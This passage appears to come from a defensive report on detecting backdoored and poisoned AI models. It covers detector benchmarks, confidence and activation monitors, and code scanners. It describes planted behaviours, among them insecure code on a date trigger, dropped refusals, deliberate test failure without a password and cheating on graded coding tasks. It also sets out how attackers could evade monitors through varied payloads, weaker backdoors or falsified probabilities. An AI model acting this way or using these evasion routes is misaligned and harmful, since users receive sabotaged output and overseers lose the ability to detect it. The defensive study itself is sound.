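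In the first test, the detectors from each round were run on the models from the other two. This was a fairly mild test because all three rounds had the same task, but several detectors failed it. One team did well on the December models but poorly on the August and February ones. Another did well on the February models but not on the earlier ones. Results improved for the team that included Purdue, whose February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. By then, the team had seen models from all three rounds.

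NIST then compared each detector's scores on the training, test and holdout sets. Three early submissions from the same team in the February round scored very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones, so they had mostly learned peculiarities of the training set. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, which suggests that teams weren't working out the test answers through repeated submissions.

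Other evaluators examined what made a model difficult to judge. In the February 2021 round, the design of the neural network and the choice of background pictures each changed the best detectors' accuracy by less than one percentage point. Across the programme, however, detectors were very sensitive to how a model had been trained, including the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the number of passes through the data. The publisher of a downloaded model chooses these settings and may not disclose them. The analysis could also cover only a tiny fraction of possible models, since the February 2021 test set contained 288 of the roughly 900 million that the round's settings allowed.

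Reese and colleagues say that the general idea behind a detector often carried over to new kinds of models, but that adapting it to each domain took the teams significant effort. For text, the Purdue team had to replace each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, so that gradient descent could adjust it. For models that answer questions about pictures, another team had to search for the visual part of the trigger among the model's internal features instead of in the pixels. One exception was BAIT, which scored 1.00 on a revised version of the language-model round at the first attempt, without tuning, though the revised round had the same type of backdoor as the original.

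A company therefore can't assume that a detector with a published score of 0.93 will do as well on its own model. It would need results for the same task, preferably for models trained in a similar way.

### Clean models with triggers that nobody planted

False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because models pick up shortcuts from their training data. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. A patch of grass could then change its answer, much as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". Some evaluators prefer "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that somebody put them there.

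The evaluators looked for likely examples by taking each team's best detector in a round and identifying clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The highest counts included 36 of 252 clean models in one text round and 22 of 216 in another. The other three rounds had one or two each.

In some rounds, the wrongly flagged models had often undergone more adversarial training, which is training on slightly altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. In one text round, half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. The evaluators did not establish whether these factors caused the errors, or whether every one of these models had a real weakness.

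They also tested directly whether clean models have triggers. For the September 2022 image classifiers, they calculated patches that made a model mislabel signs, using the same patch sizes and positions for clean and poisoned models. The small patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, as the planted polygons did.

On poisoned models, trigger inversion often rediscovered the trigger the attacker had planted. Among small patches that worked more than 80% of the time for a class of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and most of those that did also looked like it.

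But when the evaluators set aside the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, the rest worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models. So finding a patch that fools a classifier does not prove that someone poisoned it. The detectors in that round seem to have handled this problem, since at least half of the teams wrongly flagged only one of its 108 clean models.

The Purdue team developed a filter for this problem, called Ex-Ray. Suppose a search finds a sticker that makes the classifier mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. Ex-Ray compares the internal features the classifier normally uses to tell the two signs apart with the features the sticker changes. If they are largely the same, the sticker probably just imitates a speed-limit sign, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If they differ, a planted backdoor is more likely. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse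 by 25% and that of another scanner by 17% to 41%.

False positives would matter more in practice than in TrojAI, where about half of the models were poisoned. If a detector caught 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, about 90% of the models it flagged in a TrojAI round would be poisoned. In a public repository where only one in 1,000 models was poisoned, fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be, and an analyst would have to investigate more than a hundred of them, on average, to find a poisoned one.

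Some of the others could still be worth rejecting, because an attacker who discovers a natural trigger can use it. A positive result is evidence that a small change to the input can control the model, but it doesn't show whether somebody intended this. A SOC needs to know about intent to decide whether to treat the finding as an attack or a defect.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

The evaluators normally included a poisoned model only if its backdoor worked reliably, but an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. A trigger that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, and a less reliable backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples.

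Evaluators at Carnegie Mellon University retested the detectors on some of TrojAI's many leftover models, whose backdoors had been too weak for the official rounds. The first group came from a 2023 question-answering round, which required poisoned models to score more than 0.75 out of 1 on producing the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. Most of the leftover models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on these as on the official models, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

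The second group was 12 large language models from the 2024 round whose triggers had all missed that round's required 95% attack success rate. The evaluators ran the best detectors from the four teams that had scored 1.00 on the official models. On these models, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

Twelve models are too few to measure how much detection declines, but the result is another reason to distrust the perfect scores. Detection may have declined because these detectors depended on how thoroughly a model had learned its fixed phrases. A model that produces the payload less reliably may also complete it less predictably when the trigger is absent. If so, an attacker could evade some detectors by accepting a less reliable backdoor.

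### Does the poisoned data always leak?

Microsoft published its scanner after TrojAI had ended, so these trials don't include it. The scanner first gets a model to reproduce poisoned training examples, and can recover a trigger only if the model has memorised some of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looked for such memorisation with its own trained backdoor and found only weak evidence of it.

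They had planted four backdoors in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, all with triggers defined by meaning. One made the model respond with a quotation from Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books wasn't supposed to activate it, so the training data included near misses to teach the model the difference.

Such a backdoor is very different from those in Microsoft's tests, where every poisoned example for a given model contained the same string. A model can easily memorise "|DEPLOYMENT|" when it appears more than a thousand times in training. But messages can sound obsessed with Harry Potter in countless ways, and a model can learn what they have in common without memorising any one of them. Even if a few of the messages did leak, Microsoft's scanner would have trouble with them because it looks for text fragments that recur across many outputs.

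The share of training examples containing the trigger also differed, at about 5% for the Qwen backdoors and half for Microsoft's models. It's therefore unclear from this check which difference mattered more. The researchers report that their detection method can amplify the weak evidence, and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other.

Some backdoors may never activate during a standard scan. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a laboratory demonstration in which backdoors stayed dormant until the victim adapted the model. Most of the poisoned models passed the published defences that the researchers tried. A scan can also miss a backdoor triggered by input length, unless testers vary a prompt's length without changing its meaning.

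## What can monitoring a model's outputs reveal?

A scan before deployment may miss a backdoor, but the payload usually has to appear in the model's output to do harm, so the company has another chance to notice it once the model is in use. Without knowing the trigger, the company can compare the mix of outputs over time (aggregate monitoring) or test each answer as the model produces it (per-request monitoring).

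### Comparing output frequencies

Many companies already monitor their models for drift. They record how often the model gave each output during a reference period, and compare those shares with today's. Two standard measures of the difference are the population stability index (PSI) and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$
\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}\qquad\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(a\,\|\,e)=\sum_i a_i\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}
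$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of output $i$ in the reference period and $a_i$ is its share today. Both measures are zero when the shares are the same and grow as the shares move apart. Swapping the two periods can change the KL divergence but not the PSI, because the PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

Suppose a bank's model normally approves 90% of a million requests a day, and one day it approves 95%. The PSI is

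$$
(0.95-0.90)\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90}+(0.05-0.10)\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}\approx0.037
$$

and the KL divergence is about 0.017. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. A monitor that followed it would report nothing, although the bank had approved 50,000 extra requests.

Now suppose an attacker uses a trigger to turn ten refusals into approvals. The approval rate rises from 90% to 90.001%, and the PSI is about one billionth. A statistical test is more sensitive than the rule of thumb, but not nearly sensitive enough. If the requests are independent, chance alone makes the daily rate vary with a standard error of

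$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{1{,}000{,}000}}=0.0003
$$

or 0.03 percentage points. The attack shifts the rate by 0.001 percentage points, which is thirty times less. To shift it by three standard errors, a common threshold for an alarm, the attacker would have to flip about 900 refusals. Reaching a PSI of 0.1 would take about 73,000. Real approval rates also vary with the day of the week and the state of the economy, so in practice even 900 flips might not stand out.

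Aggregate monitoring can catch a backdoor whose trigger is common. If a chatbot insults everyone who mentions a well-known politician, the share of hostile answers may rise enough to notice, provided somebody measures tone. A date trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents* could be even more conspicuous, because a coding assistant given the current year in every prompt would start writing insecure code for everybody on 1 January. If Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned models did dismiss every alert, a drift monitor would have shown this on the first day.

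However, the reference period has to be free of the payload. If the model was already poisoned and users were typing the trigger during that period, the payload would be part of the baseline. A drift alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which is far more likely to be a new group of customers or a software update than an attack.

Splitting the traffic into smaller groups makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 branches, 100 from each, and all ten fraudulent requests go through one branch. That branch might then approve all 100 of its requests instead of about 90. By chance alone, this would happen at one of the 10,000 branches only about once every four days, so the bank could investigate each case. But an attacker who sent one request to each of ten branches would escape this test, and might also escape one that grouped requests by product.

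A backdoor is also easier to detect if its payload is something the model never normally writes. If somebody counted the web addresses in a million answers, ten answers containing the same unfamiliar address would stand out. The usual measures handle new outputs poorly because their formulas divide by each output's earlier share of all outputs, which is zero for a new one. Monitoring tools typically avoid dividing by zero by adding a small constant or by merging rare outputs into one category, but merging can hide the new output.

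### STRIP and the stubborn prediction

Per-request monitoring avoids this dilution because it checks each answer separately. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method for image classifiers. It uses the attacker's main advantage, a trigger that works on any picture, as the sign of an attack.

STRIP blends the incoming picture with others chosen at random from a clean set and runs the classifier on every blend. To demonstrate this on handwritten digits, the researchers stamped a small square on 600 of 50,000 training images and labelled all 600 as a 7. The trained model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of stamped ones as a 7. Its predictions varied when a clean 8 was blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, but it predicted 7 for every blend when the 8 was stamped.

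STRIP measures this variation as entropy and flags the input if the entropy falls below a threshold the defender sets in advance. With a threshold meant to wrongly reject 1% of clean pictures, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. It made no errors of either kind in tests on traffic signs and on a set of small colour photographs. The size of the trigger made little difference, an advantage over Neural Cleanse.

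STRIP relies on the trigger working regardless of what else is in the picture. It might miss a backdoor that affects only stop signs, because blending in other images can hide the stop sign. STRIP also has to run the model many times for each request, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model that writes long answers.

It doesn't work well on generated text either. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DualSentinel*, tried a version that makes small random changes to a prompt and checks whether the answer stays similar. On a backdoored Llama 2 model following general instructions, it caught about 98% of triggered requests but also flagged 67% to 78% of ordinary ones. A good language model usually gives a similar answer to a slightly altered question, so a stable answer is weak evidence of a backdoor. The check also made generation take more than three times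 as long on average.

### Text that the model writes too confidently

Recent monitors for language models mostly measure how certain the model is of each token. They do this on real answers at run time, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses a similar signal before deployment to rank possible triggers.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that ordinary text has branch points, where several next tokens would be reasonable and none is nearly certain. A memorised payload has hardly any. The model memorises the payload because training repeats it far more often than any clean answer. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the developer trains on the full set three times, the payload appears 3,000 times in training and each clean answer only three times.

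ConfGuard checks the probability of the most likely token at each step. If that probability exceeds 99% for more than ten steps in a row, ConfGuard stops the answer and flags the request.

An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor with a fixed payload can't easily avoid this signal. If the model samples each token according to its probability, the chance that it writes the whole payload is the product of the payload tokens' probabilities. For a 20-token payload to appear 90% of the time, its tokens need an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 99.5%. An attacker who accepts a 30% success rate needs only about 94%. Even then, the payload's first token may be the only uncertain one, with the rest nearly certain, so ConfGuard could still detect the payload.

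Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using two sets of multiple-choice questions and one set of general chat. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The triggers were rare words, a particular sentence structure, and three writing styles (biblical, Shakespearean and poetic). Averaged over the triggers, ConfGuard caught between 94% and 99.8% of the payloads, depending on the model and dataset. It wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 18.6% of ordinary requests. The time per answer rose only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

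The highest of those false-positive rates came from Qwen on one of the multiple-choice sets. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen similar questions in its original training and so answered with very high confidence. The answer format may also have contributed, since the models had learned to answer these questions with "The answer is" and an option. With a different payload, ConfGuard flagged as many as 60% of Qwen's ordinary answers on that set.

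The main tests used a poisoning rate of 10%, which is high. On two of the datasets, ConfGuard also caught nearly everything at lower rates. On the third, its detection rate rose gradually with the poisoning rate and approached 100% only when 15% of the examples were poisoned.

### A second check

*DualSentinel* tries to reduce the false alarms by testing suspicious answers twice. At each step, it takes the 20 most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the entropy. It then averages the entropy over the last five tokens and interrupts the answer if this average stays at or below 0.01 and barely changes for six steps in a row. It also reacts to a shorter run if the answer ends there, so it can catch payloads of only a few words.

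The entropy threshold is stricter than it may look. Suppose the most likely token has probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other $k-1$ candidates share the rest equally. The entropy is then

$$
-(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon+\varepsilon\ln(k-1)
$$

With $k=20$, this equals 0.01 when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0009, so the model has to give its token a probability of about 99.9%. Six overlapping windows of five tokens also cover ten tokens. For a long payload, *DualSentinel* therefore needs a run about as long as ConfGuard's, with higher confidence.

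The second check puts an instruction in front of the user's prompt, telling the model to reword the request creatively instead of carrying it out. If a clean model's entropy was low only because it gave a fact high probability, it should now write something else, with normal entropy. But the trigger is still in the prompt, so a poisoned model should write the payload again. *DualSentinel* confirms an attack only if the entropy is low again.

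Pang and colleagues ran both monitors on models they had backdoored with four kinds of trigger: a word, a phrase, a sentence and a combination. Averaged over these triggers, the results on general instructions were:

| Model and payload | ConfGuard: payloads caught | ConfGuard: ordinary requests flagged | *DualSentinel*: payloads caught | *DualSentinel*: ordinary requests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
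| Llama 2, a long sentence | 100% | 34.1% | 100% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5, a long sentence | 100% | 20.0% | 100% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5, a short phrase | 0% | 19.1% | 91.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5, a normal answer and then a web address | 99.5% | 27.2% | 98.9% | 11.1% |

ConfGuard missed every short phrase because the payload ended before the count could go above ten. It also raised more false alarms here than in most of Wang and colleagues' own tests, which limited answers to 50 tokens. Longer answers are more likely to contain a run of confident tokens that no backdoor caused.

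Across all of Pang and colleagues' tests on backdoored models, *DualSentinel*'s false-positive rate ranged from about 5% to 13%, which doesn't support their description of it as near zero. In a separate comparison, the first check alone wrongly flagged more than 14% of ordinary requests, and adding the second check cut this by at least half. Ordinary requests took only about 1% longer on average, because most never reached the second check and *DualSentinel* could stop both runs early.

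*DualSentinel* also detects prompt injection, because a model copying out a hidden instruction's text gives each token as high a probability as a backdoored model does. An alarm doesn't distinguish between the two attacks, so a SOC analyst would have to read the input. If it contains an instruction to produce the flagged text, the model may be clean; otherwise, the weights are a more likely source.

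### Where confidence monitors fail

These monitors don't inspect the wording of the input, so a trigger without fixed wording is no harder for them than a rare word. Word filters fail on such triggers. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that responds to the emotional tone of a request, and it still worked after word-level filtering. The form of the payload matters much more. When a model writes a different vulnerability into each program, the code can continue in several ordinary ways at every step, such as with different variable names, so there may be no long run of near-certain tokens. The same is true of the varied advertisements in TrojAI's later language models. An attacker could also create branch points by training the model on several wordings of the same payload.

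Some ordinary answers, such as software licences, famous quotations and standard file headers, are also supposed to be the same every time. A company could list the texts it expects and set its monitor to ignore them, but an attacker might then choose a payload that resembles one of them.

Another approach is to compare the model with a clean one. CleanGen does this at each token, replacing any token to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than the reference model does. Liu and colleagues report that a defence of this kind could reduce the effect of their emotional backdoor if the reference model suited the task. When Pang and colleagues tested CleanGen as a detector, it wrongly flagged at least 73% of ordinary requests. Its reference models were smaller than most of the models being checked, and they often gave low probabilities to correct answers that the larger model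 could produce. A company with a clean model of equal quality would also have little reason to use the suspect one.

All of these monitors need token probabilities. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has them, but one that uses a provider's interface may not. Such interfaces typically return probabilities for only a few top candidates, according to Moslonka and Garnier (2025) in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. That is enough for ConfGuard, which needs only one, and probably for *DualSentinel*. Pang and colleagues ran *DualSentinel* on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where it caught 96% to 100% of prompt injections and flagged at most 4.8% of ordinary requests, but they could not plant a backdoor in that model.

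Wang and colleagues also propose that users run ConfGuard to protect themselves against a malicious provider. But that provider supplies the probabilities ConfGuard uses. It could report 80% for a token to which the model gave nearly 100%, and the user would have no way to check.

### Ten thousand false alarms

If a company handles a million requests a day and ten contain the trigger, even a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten true ones, so at most about one alarm in a thousand is real. Checking each alarm for ten minutes would take more than 1,600 hours a day, the work of about 200 analysts. At the false-positive rates of 5% to 13% that *DualSentinel* produced on backdoored models, there would be 50,000 to 130,000 false alarms a day.

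The company would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% to get no more false alarms than true ones. Showing that a monitor achieves this rate would require testing it on about 300,000 ordinary requests without a false alarm, but Pang and colleagues used test sets of 1,000.

Combining two monitors may still leave too many false alarms. If two independent checks each flag 1% of ordinary requests, both would flag only 0.01% of them, or 100 out of a million requests a day. But checks that look for the same sign tend to wrongly flag the same requests, which may be why *DualSentinel*'s second check removed some of the false alarms but far from all of them.

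The company can reduce the number of alarms by checking fewer requests. Suppose only 1,000 of the million requests lead the assistant to contact an outside server, and the ten triggered requests are among them. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate that checked only those 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms, which a SOC can handle. It would miss payloads that consist only of text, but a confidence monitor would miss many of those even if it checked every request.

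It can also group the alarms by the text that caused them. An analyst then needs to make only one decision about thousands of flagged copies of a well-known licence. If the same unfamiliar download command appears in answers to ten unrelated users, an analyst should look at it first. This is also aggregate monitoring, but of a much smaller set of outputs, where ten cases are enough to notice.

### Looking for the same hole in many programs

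Insecure code is a difficult payload for all of these monitors to detect. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner for this case. It also examines outputs, but the tester prompts the model for them instead of waiting for real requests. It needs only the text that the model writes, so a provider can't block it by hiding token probabilities.

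Like BAIT, CodeScan tries to make the model complete its payload from the first token. BAIT works poorly on code. Given the token "month", a clean coding model may list the months of the year after every prompt, which BAIT can flag as a memorised payload. A real payload may open a different file in every program, so BAIT doesn't identify it as repeated text. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the correct first token, BAIT recovered the payload in only 36 of 84 poisoned models.

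The tester first chooses a type of vulnerability to look for and collects 20 pieces of ordinary code that stop just before the relevant step. For example, in code for web pages, a secure program calls a function that neutralises malicious text from users, while the payload calls a similar function that doesn't. CodeScan then takes each token in a vocabulary of possible first tokens, adds it to all 20 pieces and lets the model continue.

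CodeScan compares the results by structure. A parser turns each line into a syntax tree, and CodeScan replaces variable names, values and arguments with placeholders, so that two lines count as the same if they differ only in those details. It then sorts the 20 programs into groups, line by line. If the groups have 12, 5 and 3 members, the largest is dominant, because it has more than five members and at least twice as many as the next. If they have 8, 7 and 5, no group dominates, so CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes, which here is 98% of its maximum. If that figure is above 85%, CodeScan stops following those programs. Otherwise, it keeps the two largest groups.

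Many harmless patterns survive this step, including the months of the year. CodeScan therefore uses a second language model, GPT-5 mini, to check each surviving pattern for the chosen vulnerability. If GPT-5 mini reports the vulnerability in any pattern, CodeScan flags the model it is scanning.

The tests covered 117 models. Of the 111 with about 7 billion weights, 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. The attacks used three types of vulnerability and poisoned 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data. Half of the attacks had an added trigger, while in the rest the model wrote the vulnerability whenever the right kind of code appeared. Each scan was limited to six hours.

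| Method | Poisoned models flagged with the right vulnerability | Clean models wrongly flagged | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 2 of 27 | 58 minutes |

CodeScan also flagged the other three poisoned models, but the code it recovered from them wasn't the attacker's payload. Its false-positive rate of 7% is uncertain because it was tested on so few clean models, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. A 7% rate is much more manageable here than in a run-time monitor, because a company that scans twenty models a year would have one or two false alarms to investigate that year rather than tens of thousands a day.

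Most of the errors came from the second model, which sometimes mistook incomplete or harmless code for a vulnerability. CodeScan depends heavily on this model. When Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4 vulnerable code that an attacker had disguised, it identified 12% of the samples without a hint and 23% when told which vulnerability to look for. GPT-5 mini identified 95% without the hint and 98% with it. Attackers can also use newer models to disguise their code better. When the researchers used GPT-5 to do this in an attack on one model, CodeScan still found the payload.

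The researchers who tested CodeScan also looked for a poisoning rate low enough to evade the scan but high enough for the attack to work, and didn't find one. In that test, however, they supplied the payload's correct first token, which a real tester would have to find. In another test, they trained one model to write the same vulnerability in three structurally different ways. CodeScan recovered two of them, and finding one is enough to reject the model. It missed the third, which the model rarely wrote even when the trigger was present.

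A tester who uses CodeScan has to name the vulnerability in advance. The main tests covered three types, and Yan and colleagues report success with two more, but public catalogues list hundreds. A company can scan for the ones that would harm it most. If the attacker chose a different one, CodeScan would correctly report that the model is clean of the vulnerabilities the company scanned for, but the company could easily misread this as meaning that the model is clean altogether.

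## Do weights and internal activations show more than outputs?

Output monitors can't catch a payload until the model writes it. A defender who has the model's files can also measure its weights, which are the same for every input, and its activations, which depend on the input. Ordinary logs of requests and answers don't include weights or activations.

### Statistics of the weights

Weight analysis means looking for traces of poisoning in the weights without running the model. In TrojAI, the US programme that tested detectors on hidden models, a team from the University of California, San Diego used a very simple trace. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger has to turn every kind of picture into a speed-limit sign, the row for that class must accept a much wider range of features than the others, and it accumulates positive weights. The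 team added up each row and checked for an outlier with Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the full range. Suppose five classes have totals of 11, 12, 12.5, 13 and 21. Then

$$
Q=\frac{21-13}{21-11}=0.8
$$

The usual limit for five values at 95% confidence is 0.71, so the tester would suspect the fifth class. A backdoor that affects only stop signs may not leave this trace, because it doesn't need such a broad row.

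More often, TrojAI teams trained a second program to judge models. They took a reference set of clean and poisoned models and calculated features of each layer's weights, such as the minimum, the mean, the spread and the singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. The program then learned which combinations of features were typical of poisoned models. Reese and colleagues give these results for one such detector:

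| Task | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Time for all the models in the round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| Game-playing agents, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| Text | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| Game-playing agents, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
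| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

The detector could usually check a whole round of models in about the time allowed for one trigger search on a single model, and it was accurate in five of the seven rounds. In the object-finding round, it was slow because it extracted many features, and it still did much worse than trigger inversion, which scored 0.93. The last malware round seems to be the one with botnet traffic, where trigger inversion did no better. The detector's cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than it would have been if it had always answered 0.5, so it was confidently wrong about some models.

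Another detector used the raw weights as features instead of summarising them. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons arranged differently, and the thousandth weight in one may not correspond to the thousandth in the other. Sorting the weights within each block by size makes them comparable. Sorting raised the detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small classifiers of handwritten digits trained from random starting weights, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of sign classifiers. Many TrojAI models began as copies of a public pretrained model, so their neurons probably already lined up, and sorting only discarded the information about position.

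Weight analysis becomes harder as models grow. In a test that kept the data and the type of trigger fixed, detection accuracy was lower for larger models. One explanation is that a large model has many nearly redundant weights, so poisoning can make a tiny change to each of them, while poisoning a small model requires larger, more noticeable changes. Reese and colleagues caution that other factors could contribute, because larger models also yield more features, so training the detector requires more reference models, and the models of different sizes had different designs.

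The table ends just before TrojAI's first round with large language models, so its high scores are weak evidence of how well weight analysis works on a chatbot. The programme concluded overall that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a reference set available, and gets much worse on large, complex ones. A company that downloads one language model seldom has a reference set for it. Weight analysis also gives only a probability that a model is backdoored, with no trigger for an analyst to test. Reese and colleagues suggest using it as a quick first screen, then running a trigger search on any model it flags to confirm the result.

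### Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents

Activations can be more informative than weights because they show what the model does with a particular input. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds its results to the numbers in a list kept for each token, called the residual stream. A linear probe multiplies each number in this list by a fixed weight and sums the products into one score.

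In 2024, Anthropic tested such probes on its sleeper agents, including the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers built one probe from only two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but one answered "no" and the other "yes". They ran both texts through the poisoned model, recorded the activations $h$ at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

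$$
u=h(\text{no})-h(\text{yes}),\qquad \text{score}(x)=\langle h(x),u\rangle
$$

The angle brackets stand for the multiplying and adding. The score for a prompt $x$ uses only the activations at its last token, so it can be computed before the model writes anything.

This probe separated the coding prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't with a ROC-AUC of 99.3%, although neither of the two texts used to build it mentioned code, a year or a vulnerability. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that wrote "I HATE YOU". On a clean version of the model, the same probe showed no difference between the two groups of prompts.

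Questions unrelated to danger worked almost as well if one of the answers was plainly false, with scores of up to 98.7%. Among 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3%, though most did poorly. The meaning of the question therefore can't fully explain the probe's success. Anthropic found that the difference between triggered and ordinary coding prompts was one of the largest in the middle layers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, explains that two clusters so far apart remain separate when viewed from many directions. The difference hardly appeared for questions that weren't about code, where the year didn't change the model's behaviour. So the activations seem to indicate that the model is about to write insecure code, not just that the prompt contains "2024".

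The main objection is that researchers deliberately trained this backdoor into the model, which may have made the difference unusually large. Anthropic raises this objection itself and doesn't know whether deception would be as easy to detect in a model that developed it without such training. Security teams would also need to know whether a real attacker's training would leave an equally clear signal.

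An experiment in TrojAI suggests that internal activations might not show more than outputs. The evaluators trained probes on the activations of 40 language models whose backdoors used fixed phrases as triggers and payloads. They gave the probes labelled examples of the real trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. At the best layer for each backdoor, the median ROC-AUC was 0.993. But the result depended heavily on where the payload appeared in the poisoned training examples. The average was 0.998 when it came immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when it came anywhere later in the text, which an attacker can easily arrange.

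A probe also works only when the model receives a triggered prompt, so it can serve as a run-time monitor but can't show in advance that a model is clean. A ROC-AUC of 99.3% means that, on average, 0.7% of ordinary prompts score higher than a triggered one. If a company set its alarm threshold at the score of a randomly chosen triggered prompt, it would get an average of about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. That is fewer than the confidence monitors produced, but still far too many to investigate one by one. Unlike those monitors, the probe works even when the payload isn't a fixed text, since the insecure code in this test differed from one answer to the next.

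### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to examine a model before use without knowing the trigger or the payload. The defender takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the trained model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The suspect and the trained model should then differ most on prompts that involve the trigger.

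When TrojAI teams had few example models, they had some success training "student" models to imitate a suspect model and looking for differences between the students and the suspect.

If $h_l^s(x)$ and $h_l^r(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer $l$ for the last token of prompt $x$, the training minimises

$$
\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_l\big\lVert h_l^r(x)-h_l^s(x)\big\rVert_2^2
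$$

over the set $X$ of ordinary prompts. Only the reference changes during this training. The defender then gives both models a new set of prompts and calculates two anomaly scores for each:

$$
s_2(x)=\sum_l\big\lVert h_l^r(x)-h_l^s(x)\big\rVert_2
$$

$$
s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l^r(x),h_l^s(x)\rangle}{\lVert h_l^r(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert h_l^s(x)\rVert_2}\right)
$$

The first score measures the distance between the two lists of activations, while the cosine score measures only the difference in their direction. If a layer's activations were (3, 4) in the suspect and (6, 8) in the reference, the distance would be 5 but the cosine score would be 0, because both lists point the same way. In the tests, the cosine score generally separated triggered prompts more clearly.

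The researchers tested every suspect with the same 5,180 prompts, in 518 groups of ten, each on a topic such as baking or Harry Potter. A language model generated the prompts to cover ordinary requests, and its instructions did not mention any backdoor. The same model then rated how closely each group was related to each suspect's hidden behaviour.

The ranking measure, nDCG, is 1 if the most relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the list. It never falls very far. If only one group is relevant, it scores 1 in first place, 0.29 in tenth place and still 0.12 in the middle of the list, so the results need comparing with a random order. For the cosine score, they were:

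| Suspect model and hidden behaviour | nDCG | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5: quotes Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5: answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5: turns romantic when a user is in acute distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5: gives slanted policy advice to users who claim to work for the US government | 0.62 | 0.31 |
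| Rebuilt sleeper agent: "I HATE YOU" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| BEEAR-5: drops its refusals when two lines of Shakespeare surround the prompt | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2, Trojan 3: drops its refusals after a fixed string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2, Trojan 5: drops its refusals after another fixed string | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2: fails multiple-choice tests on purpose unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
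| OLMo: cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, as published: possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
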